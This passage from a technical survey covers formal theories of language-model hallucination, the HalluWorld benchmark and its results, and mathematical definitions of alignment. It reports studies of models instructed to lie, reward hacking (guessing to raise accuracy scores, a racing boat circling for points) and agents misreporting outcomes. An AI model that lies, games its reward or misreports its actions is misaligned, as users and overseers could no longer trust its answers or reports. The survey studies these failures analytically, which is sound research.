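In 1980, Dana Angluin showed that identification is possible exactly when every candidate has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that is not contained in any strictly smaller candidate. Most interesting collections fail this test. For example, the number 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, but "all integers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits inside "from $-n$ up" for some $n$.

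This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' positive theorem that a model can learn any function on a known list. Their examples pair each prompt with its only correct response, so each example also rules out every other response to that prompt. In Gold's game, the examples never rule out a candidate language that contains the correct one plus extra strings.

### How the learner stops hallucinating

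Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable collection, meaning every collection whose members can be put in a numbered list. The learner cannot simply generate from the first candidate that contains all the revealed strings, because if that candidate contains all of $K$ and other strings too, no revealed string will ever rule it out.

They therefore call a candidate *critical* if it contains everything revealed so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that does. At step $t$, the learner looks at the first $t$ candidates, takes the last critical one, and outputs its first unrevealed string. In this example, $L_n$ is the positive multiples of $n$ and the target is $L_4$:

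| Step | Number revealed | Candidates that still fit | Last critical candidate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | $L_1$ | $L_1$ | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 24 | $L_1, L_2$ | $L_2$ | 2 (wrong) |
| 3 | 36 | $L_1, L_2, L_3$ | $L_2$ | 2 (wrong) |
| 4 | 8 | $L_1, L_2, L_4$ | $L_4$ | 4 (right) |

At step 3, $L_3$ fits but is not critical, because some multiples of 3 are odd. The number 8 then eliminates $L_3$, which makes $L_4$ critical.

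The general proof works in the same way. Only finitely many candidates come before $K$ on the list. Any that does not contain the whole of $K$ lacks some string in it, and drops out when the adversary reveals that string. The earlier candidates that remain all contain $K$, so $K$ is critical from then on. Every critical candidate further down the list is a subset of $K$, so the learner can safely generate from it without ever finding out which candidate is the target. (No program can always decide whether one infinite language is a subset of another, so the final algorithm compares finite portions and gradually enlarges them.)

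### Validity and breadth

A learner can generate only valid text while producing little of the target language. In the integer example, a learner that always outputs the next number up will never produce a new negative number after the adversary reveals 0, even if the target is all integers. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) mentions a more extreme case, a model that only outputs "I am a language model".

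They study a model trained on a set $S$ of $n$ random examples from $K$. Its *support* is the set of strings that it outputs with probability above zero. They define two properties, each of which must hold with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows:

$$\text{consistency: } \text{supp} \subseteq K \setminus S \qquad\qquad \text{breadth: } \text{supp} \supseteq K \setminus S$$

Here $K \setminus S$ is the set of valid strings that are not in the training data. A consistent model produces only strings in this set, and a model with breadth can produce all of them. The paper calls a lack of breadth "mode collapse", a term from earlier research on image generators.

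Their main theorem is that if a collection is not identifiable, no model can have both properties, provided that a program can decide which strings are in the model's support. Models that write one token at a time satisfy this condition. Consistency alone is possible for every countable collection, and the probability of failure falls exponentially with $n$.

The proof shows that a model with both properties would let an observer identify the target $K$, which is impossible. The observer could go through the first $t$ strings in a list of all possible strings, check which of them the model can produce or saw in training, and guess the first candidate that agrees on all $t$. Each wrong candidate before $K$ differs from $K$ on some string, so it is eventually ruled out as $t$ grows. Kalavasis and colleagues credit Charikar and Pabbaraju with finding, in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation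 in the Limit* (2024), a collection for which the trade-off holds without the condition on the support.

Like Floridi and colleagues' condition, these definitions ignore how probable each string is. An LLM with ordinary sampling can output any string, so it has perfect breadth and is inconsistent, whatever it has learned. The theorem is more informative about programs that exclude improbable tokens. Even then, a model that can't produce one obscure truth counts as lacking breadth, just like a model that can produce only one sentence.

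### How much of the language a learner can cover

In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) replace this yes-or-no property with a fraction. They put the strings of $K$ in a fixed order and calculate the share of the first $n$ strings that the learner ever outputs. The *lower density* is the limit inferior of this share as $n$ grows, roughly the lowest value the share keeps returning to.

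Their first algorithm guaranteed a lower density of at least 1/8, according to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026). A later one raised this to 1/2 for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because strings that the adversary reveals before the learner outputs them don't count toward its density. A learner can therefore stop hallucinating and still cover half of the language, which makes the trade-off look much milder. However, density counts everything the learner outputs over an infinite run, while Kalavasis and colleagues' breadth concerns what one trained model can produce.

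*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) considers an adversary who permanently withholds part of the language. If the adversary reveals only a tenth of it, the best known guarantee for a learner that eventually stops hallucinating is 5% coverage. The paper raises this to 90% by allowing increasingly rare errors. At steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the learner tries the next string on a list of all possible strings, whether or not it is likely to be valid. It makes only 19 such guesses in the first million steps, so they hardly affect its error rate, but it eventually reaches every withheld string. This would be extremely slow, since the hundredth guess comes at step $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Guessing more often would speed this up but cause more errors early on.

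Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) prove in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that for every rate $\beta$ above zero and up to 1, there is a collection of languages for which a learner can keep its long-run share of wrong outputs to $\beta$ but no lower. These collections are uncountable, meaning that their languages cannot all be put on a numbered list, even an infinite one. The languages that programs can recognise can all be put on such a list, so these limits apply only to collections that include languages no program can recognise.

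### Detecting hallucinations from examples

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) uses the same game to study detection. It represents the LLM by the set $G$ of strings that the LLM can output. The detector receives the strings of $K$ one by one and can check whether any given string is in $G$. At each step it must decide whether $G$ contains any string outside $K$, and it succeeds if its answers are correct from some step onward.

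They prove that detection is possible for exactly the collections that are identifiable. If a program can identify $K$, it can compare $G$ with $K$ on more and more strings, and it will find a false string if $G$ contains one. Conversely, suppose we have a working detector. We run it on each candidate language as if that candidate were the LLM, and guess the first candidate that contains all the revealed strings and passes the detector. Earlier candidates that lack part of $K$ drop out, as before. Those that contain all of $K$ and more include false strings, so the detector eventually rejects them, and the guess settles on $K$.

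Karbasi and colleagues give the multiples of an unknown number as a case where detection is impossible. This is a mistake, because that collection is identifiable and so detection is possible by their own theorem. The integer example above correctly illustrates a case where detection is impossible.

Hallucination detection becomes possible for every countable collection when the examples include false strings labelled as false. In this version, the adversary lists every possible string with the correct label, true or false. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as a string labelled false turns out to be in $G$. This works because the adversary eventually lists any false string that $G$ contains. Kalavasis and colleagues show that negative examples also let a generator achieve both consistency and breadth.

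Both papers present these results as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The support is limited because the theorem assumes that every text is labeled correctly, whereas human raters label a finite number of responses and make mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it can work when some labels are wrong.

The impossibility result also depends on $G$ being infinite. If responses have a maximum length, $G$ is finite, and a detector can report a hallucination until every string in $G$ has appeared among the true examples. This detector is eventually right for any collection and needs no negative examples. It meets the definition but is useless in practice, because it treats every true statement as false until that statement appears among the examples.

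A verdict on the whole of $G$ is not what most users need anyway. For an LLM that can output any string, "this model hallucinates" is always correct. A doctor or lawyer wants to know whether a particular answer is false. (Whether a model can judge this about its own answers is the subject of a later section.)

### Text that is valid but harmful

True statements can be dangerous to publish. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) add a harmful language $H$, which may overlap with $K$. The adversary reveals strings from both languages and labels each string with the language it comes from. The learner must eventually output only new strings that are in $K$ but not in $H$. If only finitely many such strings exist, or none, it must output a special symbol instead. They conclude that this task is at least as hard as identification, and so impossible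 in general.

A version of the integer example shows why. Let $K$ be all integers, and let $H$ be either all integers or all integers from $-n$ up, for some $n$. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on as harmful until the learner outputs a number. The learner must eventually do so, since the negative numbers may all be safe. The adversary then reveals that −1 is harmful, waits for another number, reveals −2, and so on. In the end every integer is harmful, so the learner should have settled on the special symbol, but it has output numbers infinitely often. Unlike in detection, labels don't help here, because the adversary never confirms that a string is safe.

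The paper's proof differs from the direct argument above and has a gap. It uses a safe generator to sort the candidates that still fit, placing smaller languages before larger ones that contain them, and relies on the claim that the first in the list will eventually be $K$. If $K$ is all integers and the other candidates are the sets of integers from $-n$ up, for each $n$, the first will always be one of those smaller languages. The direct argument still shows that safe generation is impossible in general under the strict definition, which requires the learner to recognise when no safe strings are left to output. A learner that always output the special symbol would never output a harmful string, but it would fail whenever infinitely many safe strings existed.

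### False examples and finite time

Most of these results assume that every example is correct, which is not true of any large training corpus. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, let the adversary include a finite number of false strings. They found a collection of languages from which a learner can generate valid strings despite any finite number of false ones, but only if it knows that number in advance. Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, extend the analysis to infinitely many false strings, including cases where their share of the data shrinks towards zero. There is no obvious reason for the share of false statements in web text to shrink as developers collect more of it.

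A more serious problem is how long the learner can take. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner stops hallucinating after a finite number of steps, but it can't detect when it has reached that point. For a finite list of candidates, they prove that some fixed number of examples is always enough. For infinite lists there may be no such number, and Anastasopoulos and colleagues cite work showing that even simple classes of formal languages can require more examples than any computable bound. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to work out how often a model trained on a particular corpus will be wrong. The singleton bound in the previous section addresses that kind of question.

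## Hallucination as a false claim about a specified world

In the generation game, the adversary picks the true language, and the theory takes it as given. An evaluator of a real model has to choose a source of truth, such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page. Liu and colleagues' definition, published in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, includes this choice and a rule for settling conflicts between sources.

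### The parts of the definition

The *reference world* is $W = (S, H, R)$. $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $H$ is the set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier messages, and $R$ contains the rules for which states and histories can occur together. In chess, a state is a position and a history is the list of moves that led to it. The definition has three more parts:

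- The *view function* $V(W,x)$ picks out the part of the world available to the model for input $x$, for example the current board without the earlier moves.
- The *conflict policy* $P$ determines which source wins when two disagree.
- The *truth function* $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ labels each atomic claim $c$, meaning a claim small enough to check on its own, as true, false or unknown.

If $C(y)$ is the set of atomic claims that a user can find in the output $y$, then $y$ hallucinates if and only if

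$$\exists\, c \in C(y):\ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations. A model's summary says that the company exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. Claim extraction splits the summary into a true claim about revenue and a false one about expectations, so the summary contains a hallucination.

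An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one false claim, so longer answers are more likely to count. If each claim is true with probability 99%, independently of the others, an answer with 100 claims has a 63% chance of being a hallucination. "I don't know" is never a hallucination because it makes no claim about the world. The same is true under Floridi and colleagues' condition.

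The view function does not appear in the condition, so it helps explain an error but does not directly affect the verdict. In another example, a model answers from memory that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The view is empty because the prompt supplies no documents, but the claim is still false according to the Nobel records in $W$.

### The same sentence under two policies

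In the Sherlock Holmes case, where the prompt gives his address as 221B Baker Street, the verdict on each reply depends on the policy:

| Claim in the reply | The prompt overrides outside knowledge | Real-world facts override the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street | True | False: a hallucination |
| Holmes is fictional and has no real address | False: a hallucination | True |

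Two benchmarks could therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders without either benchmark being wrong. Hex can express this difference as two queries. Liu and colleagues' version is easier to apply when there are many sources, because the evaluator can write down an order of precedence once.

Applying a stated policy consistently is harder. In a third example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in the country. Liu and colleagues judge the first claim against the real world and label it false. They judge the second against the film and label it unknown, because the film's Freedonia might have any population. Judged against the real world, the second claim would also be false,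 because a country that doesn't exist has no population.

The value "unknown" also weakens the claim that this definition unifies the earlier ones. Suppose a biography of Nancy Pelosi doesn't mention her birthplace, and a model's summary adds, correctly, that she was born in Baltimore. Summarisation researchers have traditionally called this an extrinsic hallucination. If the document is the only source of truth, the added claim is unknown, so the new definition doesn't count it as a hallucination. The evaluator can add a rule that anything the document omits is false. The definition then matches the older usage, but only because it labels a true statement about Pelosi as false.

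### The missing "Submit" button

The definition also covers agents, meaning models that act on a computer. In Liu and colleagues' example, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form, but the form has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. The agent says it will click the Submit button and issues a command to click an element called "submit-btn". The web page is the reference world, and the policy is that instructions can't override it. The claim that a Submit button exists is false, so the agent has hallucinated.

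The evaluator inferred a claim that the button exists from the agent's attempt to click it, although the agent never stated this. Claim extraction here therefore includes whatever an action presupposes, and evaluators may disagree about what that is. If the agent had clicked "Confirm Payment" while calling it "the Submit button", one evaluator might extract a false claim about the label and another might see a reasonable description. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark designers still have to choose how to extract claims, and that hedged claims may need separate rules.

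Liu and colleagues would class clicking "Cancel" by mistake as a planning error rather than a hallucination if the model's beliefs were correct but it chose the wrong action.

### False beliefs, lies and guesses

Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors in a model's internal picture of the world. They exclude planning errors. They also exclude incentive errors, in which a model may register its uncertainty but answers confidently because its training or prompt encouraged it to. However, the formal condition counts any false claim in the output as a hallucination, regardless of the network's internal state, so it does not exclude incentive errors.

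A lie is one such case. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) instructed the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie, for example about the capital of Australia. They chose questions that it nearly always answered correctly when asked plainly and wrongly when told to lie. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, reduced the lying to the level of its ordinary errors. The network evidently still had the information needed to answer correctly. The false answer "Sydney" meets Liu and colleagues' condition whether it is a lie or an honest mistake.

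The same goes for a knowing guess. A model that assigns equal probability to all 365 possible birthdays of a stranger represents its ignorance accurately, but if it samples a date and states it, the claim is almost certainly false. A false date is a hallucination under the formal condition but an incentive error under the informal account. Liu and colleagues themselves note that a model with an "excellent latent world model" could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements, which is hard to reconcile with defining hallucination as inaccurate world modelling.

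The simplest fix is to keep the formal condition and drop the claim about internal models. Evaluators could then apply the definition using outputs alone. The alternative is to add a test of what the model has stored. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) uses such a test to identify cases where a model has stored the correct answer but gives a wrong one to a particular prompt, with certainty above a set threshold.

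The extra test would be useful because the cause of an error affects which remedies work. Kim and colleagues evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The reduction methods worked far better on errors that rewording the question could correct than on other errors. Liu and colleagues' condition gives both kinds of error the same label.

### Replies to three rival views

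The first rival view is that hallucination is mainly a calibration problem, as in Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests reward guessing. Liu and colleagues reply by reversing the button example, so that the page has a Submit button but the agent's internal picture omits it. A well-calibrated agent might say it is unsure how to proceed, in which case it makes no false claim but the task still fails.

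This is a good argument that calibration is not enough to make an agent useful. It is a weaker reply about hallucination because, by Liu and colleagues' own definition, calibration has stopped the cautious agent from hallucinating, even though a different problem remains.

Liu and colleagues agree that retrieval, or better access to stored knowledge, helps with hallucination, and explain this as a change to the view function. They disagree with those who hold that it can solve the problem. They argue that a model can still misread a document or mishandle a conflict between sources, and that some questions require inference because no document contains the answer, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. Their argument is convincing, and the chess results below support it, since models made many errors even when given the whole board.

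The last objection is that summarisation, factual questions and agents need different engineering, so a single definition has no practical use. Liu and colleagues answer that people can use a common framework to predict which remedies will transfer. Retrieval should help when the reference world is a set of documents, but do little when it is the state of a running program. This is plausible, though engineers could reach the same conclusion without the framework. A stronger defence is that the framework gives evaluators a checklist for comparing benchmarks.

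For open questions about the real world, the checklist is hard to complete because no source contains every fact. Liu and colleagues suggest using a limited reference with a fixed date, such as a Wikipedia snapshot or a set of clinical guidelines. They accept that the evaluator then judges consistency with that source rather than absolute truth. If a guideline has changed since the snapshot, a model that follows the new advice counts as hallucinating.

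### HalluWorld

Games and simulators avoid this difficulty because their designers specify the whole world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, a paper from May 2026 by largely the same team, built a benchmark on this idea. It asks models questions, called probes, in three settings:

| Setting | Probes | Reference world | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds | 839, in 33 levels | Rooms on a grid, with objects, doors, fire and water | The simulator |
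| Chess | 350, of 7 kinds | Positions from real puzzles, altered by 14 random legal moves | A chess program |
| Terminal | 529, from 110 software tasks | The files and processes of a Linux computer | GPT-5.4, using recorded commands and file changes |

The probes fall into five categories:

- *Perceptual* probes ask about something directly visible, such as the colour of a ball.
- *Memory* probes require tracking earlier events. One gives a long list of chess moves without a board and asks how many black pieces were captured.
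- *Causal* probes ask what an action or rule will lead to, such as which tiles a rising flood will cover.
- *Uncertainty* probes test whether the model recognises the limits of the evidence, for example about a sealed room. Chess has none, because the board shows everything.
- *Compound* probes combine evidence from several rooms, files or stages.

In some levels, sources conflict. A notice board might describe objects that have since drifted down a river, or a signpost might contradict what the agent has seen. Under the policy for these levels, direct observation overrides written sources.

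Automatic labels make the benchmark easy to extend, but some are less reliable than others. In the terminal setting, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and answers and rated them for clarity and difficulty, and the researchers kept only those with high ratings. A fixed program marks the replies, but it compares them with GPT-5.4's answers. Even the gridworld labels need checking. In the paper's example, the grid contains 25 blue balls, but the paper marks 14 as the correct count. It also gives "red" as the colour of a ball that the grid shows as blue. These may be errors in the illustration rather than the benchmark.

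### Results in the three settings

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for three of the models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out reasoning before answering, but GPT-4o did not.

| Model and setting | Overall | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, gridworlds | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5, chess | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | – | 0.0 |
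| GPT-5.5, terminal | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, gridworlds | 6.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 25.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chess | 24.7 | 22.7 | 2.1 | 48.0 | – | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, terminal | 15.7 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 39.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o, gridworlds | 12.6 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 0.5 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o, chess | 62.9 | 51.3 | 91.7 | 53.0 | – | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o, terminal | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.3 | 35.9 | 47.1 | 39.6 |

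In the gridworlds, the strongest models rarely misread what they were shown but often failed to predict what would happen next. Strong models did little better than weak ones on causal probes. GPT-4o-mini, which had the worst overall rate at 28.1%, got 30.9% of these probes wrong, not much more than GPT-5.5. The format may account for some of the difficulty, because all nine causal levels used the same "memory" format, which combines a list of objects, a map and earlier observations, while most perceptual levels used only a list or a map.

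On one causal level, adding a board of accurate written notices raised the error rate of Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning from 28.4% to 42.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that written rules can disrupt a model's inference even when the rules are accurate.

In chess, GPT-5.5's 0.3% error rate came from a single error in about 350 questions. When the researchers added a line of standard notation in which two pieces had swapped places, its error rate rose to 4.0%, although the correct board was still visible. GPT-4o got 51.3% of the perceptual questions wrong. These were yes-or-no questions, such as whether White could legally capture a certain pawn, so random guessing might have done about as well.

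The terminal results reverse the gridworld pattern. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 made the most errors on causal probes and the fewest on uncertainty probes, but in the terminal its error rates were 0.9% on causal probes and 23.1% on uncertainty probes. The categories evidently do not measure abilities that carry over between settings. Liu and colleagues interpret the 23.1% as failures to answer "cannot determine", yet both terminal uncertainty probes printed in the paper have a definite answer, "contradicted". One asks whether the weights saved by a script had been trained on a dataset, but the script had only counted the examples and saved the weights without training.

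The definition does not fit probes whose correct answer is "cannot determine." Suppose a model says that a sealed room contains a red ball. The benchmark marks this as a hallucination because the model had no evidence. Under the formal condition, the claim is true if the simulator has put a red ball there, and at worst unknown if the evaluator considers only the visible evidence, so it is not a hallucination in either case. One could fix this by treating any definite answer as an implicit claim that the evidence is sufficient, which would be false here.

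The effect of extra reasoning also varied. Turning reasoning off raised GPT-5.5's error rate in chess from 0.3% to 48.3%. In the terminal, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 20.8% with no extended reasoning to 13.8% with the maximum, but on the gridworlds' causal probes it rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer simulation gives a model more chances to invent intermediate states. Differences between reasoning and non-reasoning models also partly reflect their token limits. Most non-reasoning models had only 256 tokens for an answer, while reasoning models had about 16,000 for thinking.

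Another experiment inserted probes mid-conversation while the model was navigating a gridworld. GPT-5.5 answered 27.4% of these probes wrongly, compared with 40.7% when it saw the same states without the navigation. Both rates are far above its headline 5.0%, so that figure is specific to one way of asking the questions.

### Whether a failed prediction is a hallucination

Under the formal definition, a wrong prediction can be a hallucination. In the Flood Room level, water advances one row at a time, so the rules and the present state determine which tiles will be dry later, and a wrong prediction about them is a false claim about the reference world. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on this level, while OpenAI's o3 was wrong 43.3% of the time.

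But o3 may have interpreted the room correctly and then miscounted the steps, which people would normally call a mistake in reasoning, not a hallucination. Counting such errors as hallucinations makes the hallucination rate the same as the error rate, at least where the model must choose an answer. In the terminal results, for example, the paper reports GPT-5.5's score both as 94.1% accuracy and as 5.9% hallucination.

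Failed predictions are still worth recording, because an agent that wrongly expects a command to succeed may later report that it did, misleading the user about something that has already happened. It seems best to reserve "hallucination" for false claims about what the model has observed or what is already the case, and to report predictions separately. HalluWorld's categories allow this, but its overall rates combine the two.

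### Newer models

The newest models in HalluWorld's main comparison include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken these, but no HalluWorld results for the newer models seem to have appeared. The nearest substitute is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The blogger arrowtsx (2026) quotes hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 48% for Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5 in *Bigger models are not the way*. Voss (2026) reported a rate of 4.2% for a Google model on an updated version of the test in November, in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly.

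GPT-5.5's hallucination rate is 86% on AA-Omniscience and 5.0% on HalluWorld's gridworlds. The rates differ partly because AA-Omniscience leaves out the questions the model answered correctly, while HalluWorld counts all questions. If the updated test uses the same formula, Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

The rest of the gap comes from differences in the reference worlds and views. AA-Omniscience tests a model's memory of facts about the real world, whereas HalluWorld's gridworld probes mostly concern a small world described in the prompt. GPT-5.5 could therefore be very reliable at describing a gridworld room and still invent the date of a real event.

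## Definitions of alignment and the limits proved from them

An evaluator can check a claim about a chess position against the board, but checking whether a model is aligned requires a record of what somebody wants, so a definition of alignment needs a source for that record. Hex avoided this problem by calling an answer misaligned only if it had the wrong type. Other researchers have defined alignment as a high reward, a property of a program, a good average score, or an agreement between people and machines.

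### A reward with a penalty for drifting

Post-training usually treats alignment as a maximisation problem. A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that rates response $y$ to prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a second network trained on people's comparisons of responses. The developer then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises, on average over prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

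Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ over responses $y$ sampled from $\pi$. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

The best possible model has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

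where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. One can check this by rewriting the objective as $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$ because the divergence is never negative.

For the question about Nancy Pelosi's birthplace, suppose raters give 1 to the answer they believe, 0 to "I don't know" and −1 to any other city. With $\beta = 1$, the toy model changes as follows, treating each first word as the whole response:

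| Response | Before training | Raters believe "Baltimore" | Raters believe "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 53.4% | 87.0% | 22.5% |
| Chicago | 19.7% | 4.3% | 61.0% |
| Washington | 19.7% | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| I don't know | 7.2% | 4.3% | 8.3% |

Halving $\beta$ strengthens both effects, to 97% for "Baltimore" with the first raters and 89% for "Chicago" with the second. By the standard of the objective, training succeeds equally well in both cases. The raters supply the intentions, and their ratings are a fixed input to the mathematics.

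*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives limits on what any training method can achieve with this kind of objective, so developers can tell how close their own method comes. The limits hold for a fixed reward and a fixed base model, and they rely on an ideal "gold" reward, so they describe how well training can follow a reward without addressing whether the reward is right.

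### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. For example, a boat in a racing game that earns points for collecting power-ups may circle to collect them instead of finishing the race. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition.

A policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. For an LLM, the situation can be the prompt and the action the response. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the policy's expected total reward under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

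$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Suppose a model can reply only "Baltimore" or "Chicago", and replies "Baltimore" with probability $p$. The true reward is 1 for "Baltimore" and 0 for "Chicago", so its expected value is $p$. If the proxy reward is 0 for "Baltimore" and 1 for "Chicago", its expected value is $1-p$, so any change in $p$ that raises one expected reward lowers the other. If the proxy reward is 5 for "Baltimore" and 2 for "Chicago", its expected value is $2 + 3p$, which ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. With two actions, every proxy ranks the policies either in the same order as the true reward or in the reverse order, unless it gives both actions the same reward.

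Skalse and colleagues prove that the same is true however many actions there are. Over all stochastic policies in any finite environment, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant across policies, they must rank all policies identically. (Their abstract says that one of the two must be constant, which leaves out the case of identical rankings.)

The theorem is more surprising with three responses. Suppose the true reward is 1 for "Baltimore", 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for "Chicago", and the proxy is accuracy, which gives 1 for "Baltimore" and 0 for the others. The proxy never scores a worse response above a better one. But if a policy moves five percentage points of probability away from "I don't know", two to "Baltimore" and three to "Chicago", the expected proxy reward rises by 0.02 and the expected true reward falls by 0.01. This is the incentive to guess that Kalai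 and colleagues found in right-or-wrong tests. The general proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action. Unless two rewards rank policies identically, some small shift in these frequencies raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other.

The theorem still applies when the policies are restricted to those whose proxy reward is within any fixed distance of the best, or to those that are nearly deterministic. The pair also remains hackable under the penalty for drifting from the starting model, since the shift in the example is small enough to stay close to that model. The penalty does limit the damage, because a small shift can change the true reward only a little.

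Finite sets of policies are an exception. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true ranking of the eight possible choices. A proxy that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The two-room proxy also reverses the true ranking once the robot may act at random. Cleaning the attic half of the time and nothing otherwise scores 0.5 by both measures, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward.

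Skalse and colleagues' second theorem states that every finite set of at least two sufficiently different policies allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by noting that no such proxy exists if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line, as in the two-action example. The paper describes the omission as minor because this case is easy to exclude.

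The paper also extends the idea from rewards to predictions. An agent whose reward perfectly captures someone's wishes may still prefer a policy that is actually worse, because its model of its surroundings is faulty. The paper calls such a model *exploitable* and proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. It also proves that the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward on a finite set of policies don't guarantee an unexploitable model.

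### Whether the definition is too strict

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the only reversal involves a behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. Training on the proxy is unlikely to find such a behaviour. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which will not solve climate change in the process. They suggest ignoring small losses of true reward, or weighting each reversal by the chance that training will encounter it.

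*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition should apply only to reasonable proxies and should specify how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. By this standard, the proxy that rewards "Chicago" isn't an example of reward hacking, because nobody could mistake it for a reward for correct answers. The accuracy proxy is still a fair example, though a loss of 0.01 might not cross the threshold.

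A narrower guarantee can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a proxy reward using human feedback and compares only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the repaired proxy. It proves, under its assumptions, that the true reward and the repaired proxy are unhackable on this set, which means that fully optimising the repaired proxy leaves the user no worse off than the reference policy would.

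All of this work assumes that a true reward exists. Skalse and colleagues' definition is symmetric, so it doesn't specify which of the two functions people care about, or who those people are. They conclude that developers should use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validate the policy before deploying it, which doesn't depend on settling either question.

### Alignment as a property of a program

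One can also define alignment without rewards, by specifying which behaviours are acceptable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines alignment as a set $P$ of computable functions. The set is non-trivial if it contains some but not all computable functions.

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that, for any non-trivial $P$, no program can read the code of an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the function it computes is in $P$. The proof uses Turing's result about the halting problem:

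1. Suppose such a checker exists, and suppose a program that never answers counts as unaligned. Choose any aligned program $Q$.
2. Take any program $A$ and input $w$, and write a new program. It first runs $A$ on $w$ and ignores the result. It then answers the user exactly as $Q$ would.
3. If $A$ stops on $w$, the new program behaves like $Q$ and is aligned. If $A$ runs forever, the new program never answers and is unaligned.
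4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether $A$ stops, which no program can always determine.

If silence counts as aligned, the same argument works with an unaligned program in place of $Q$.

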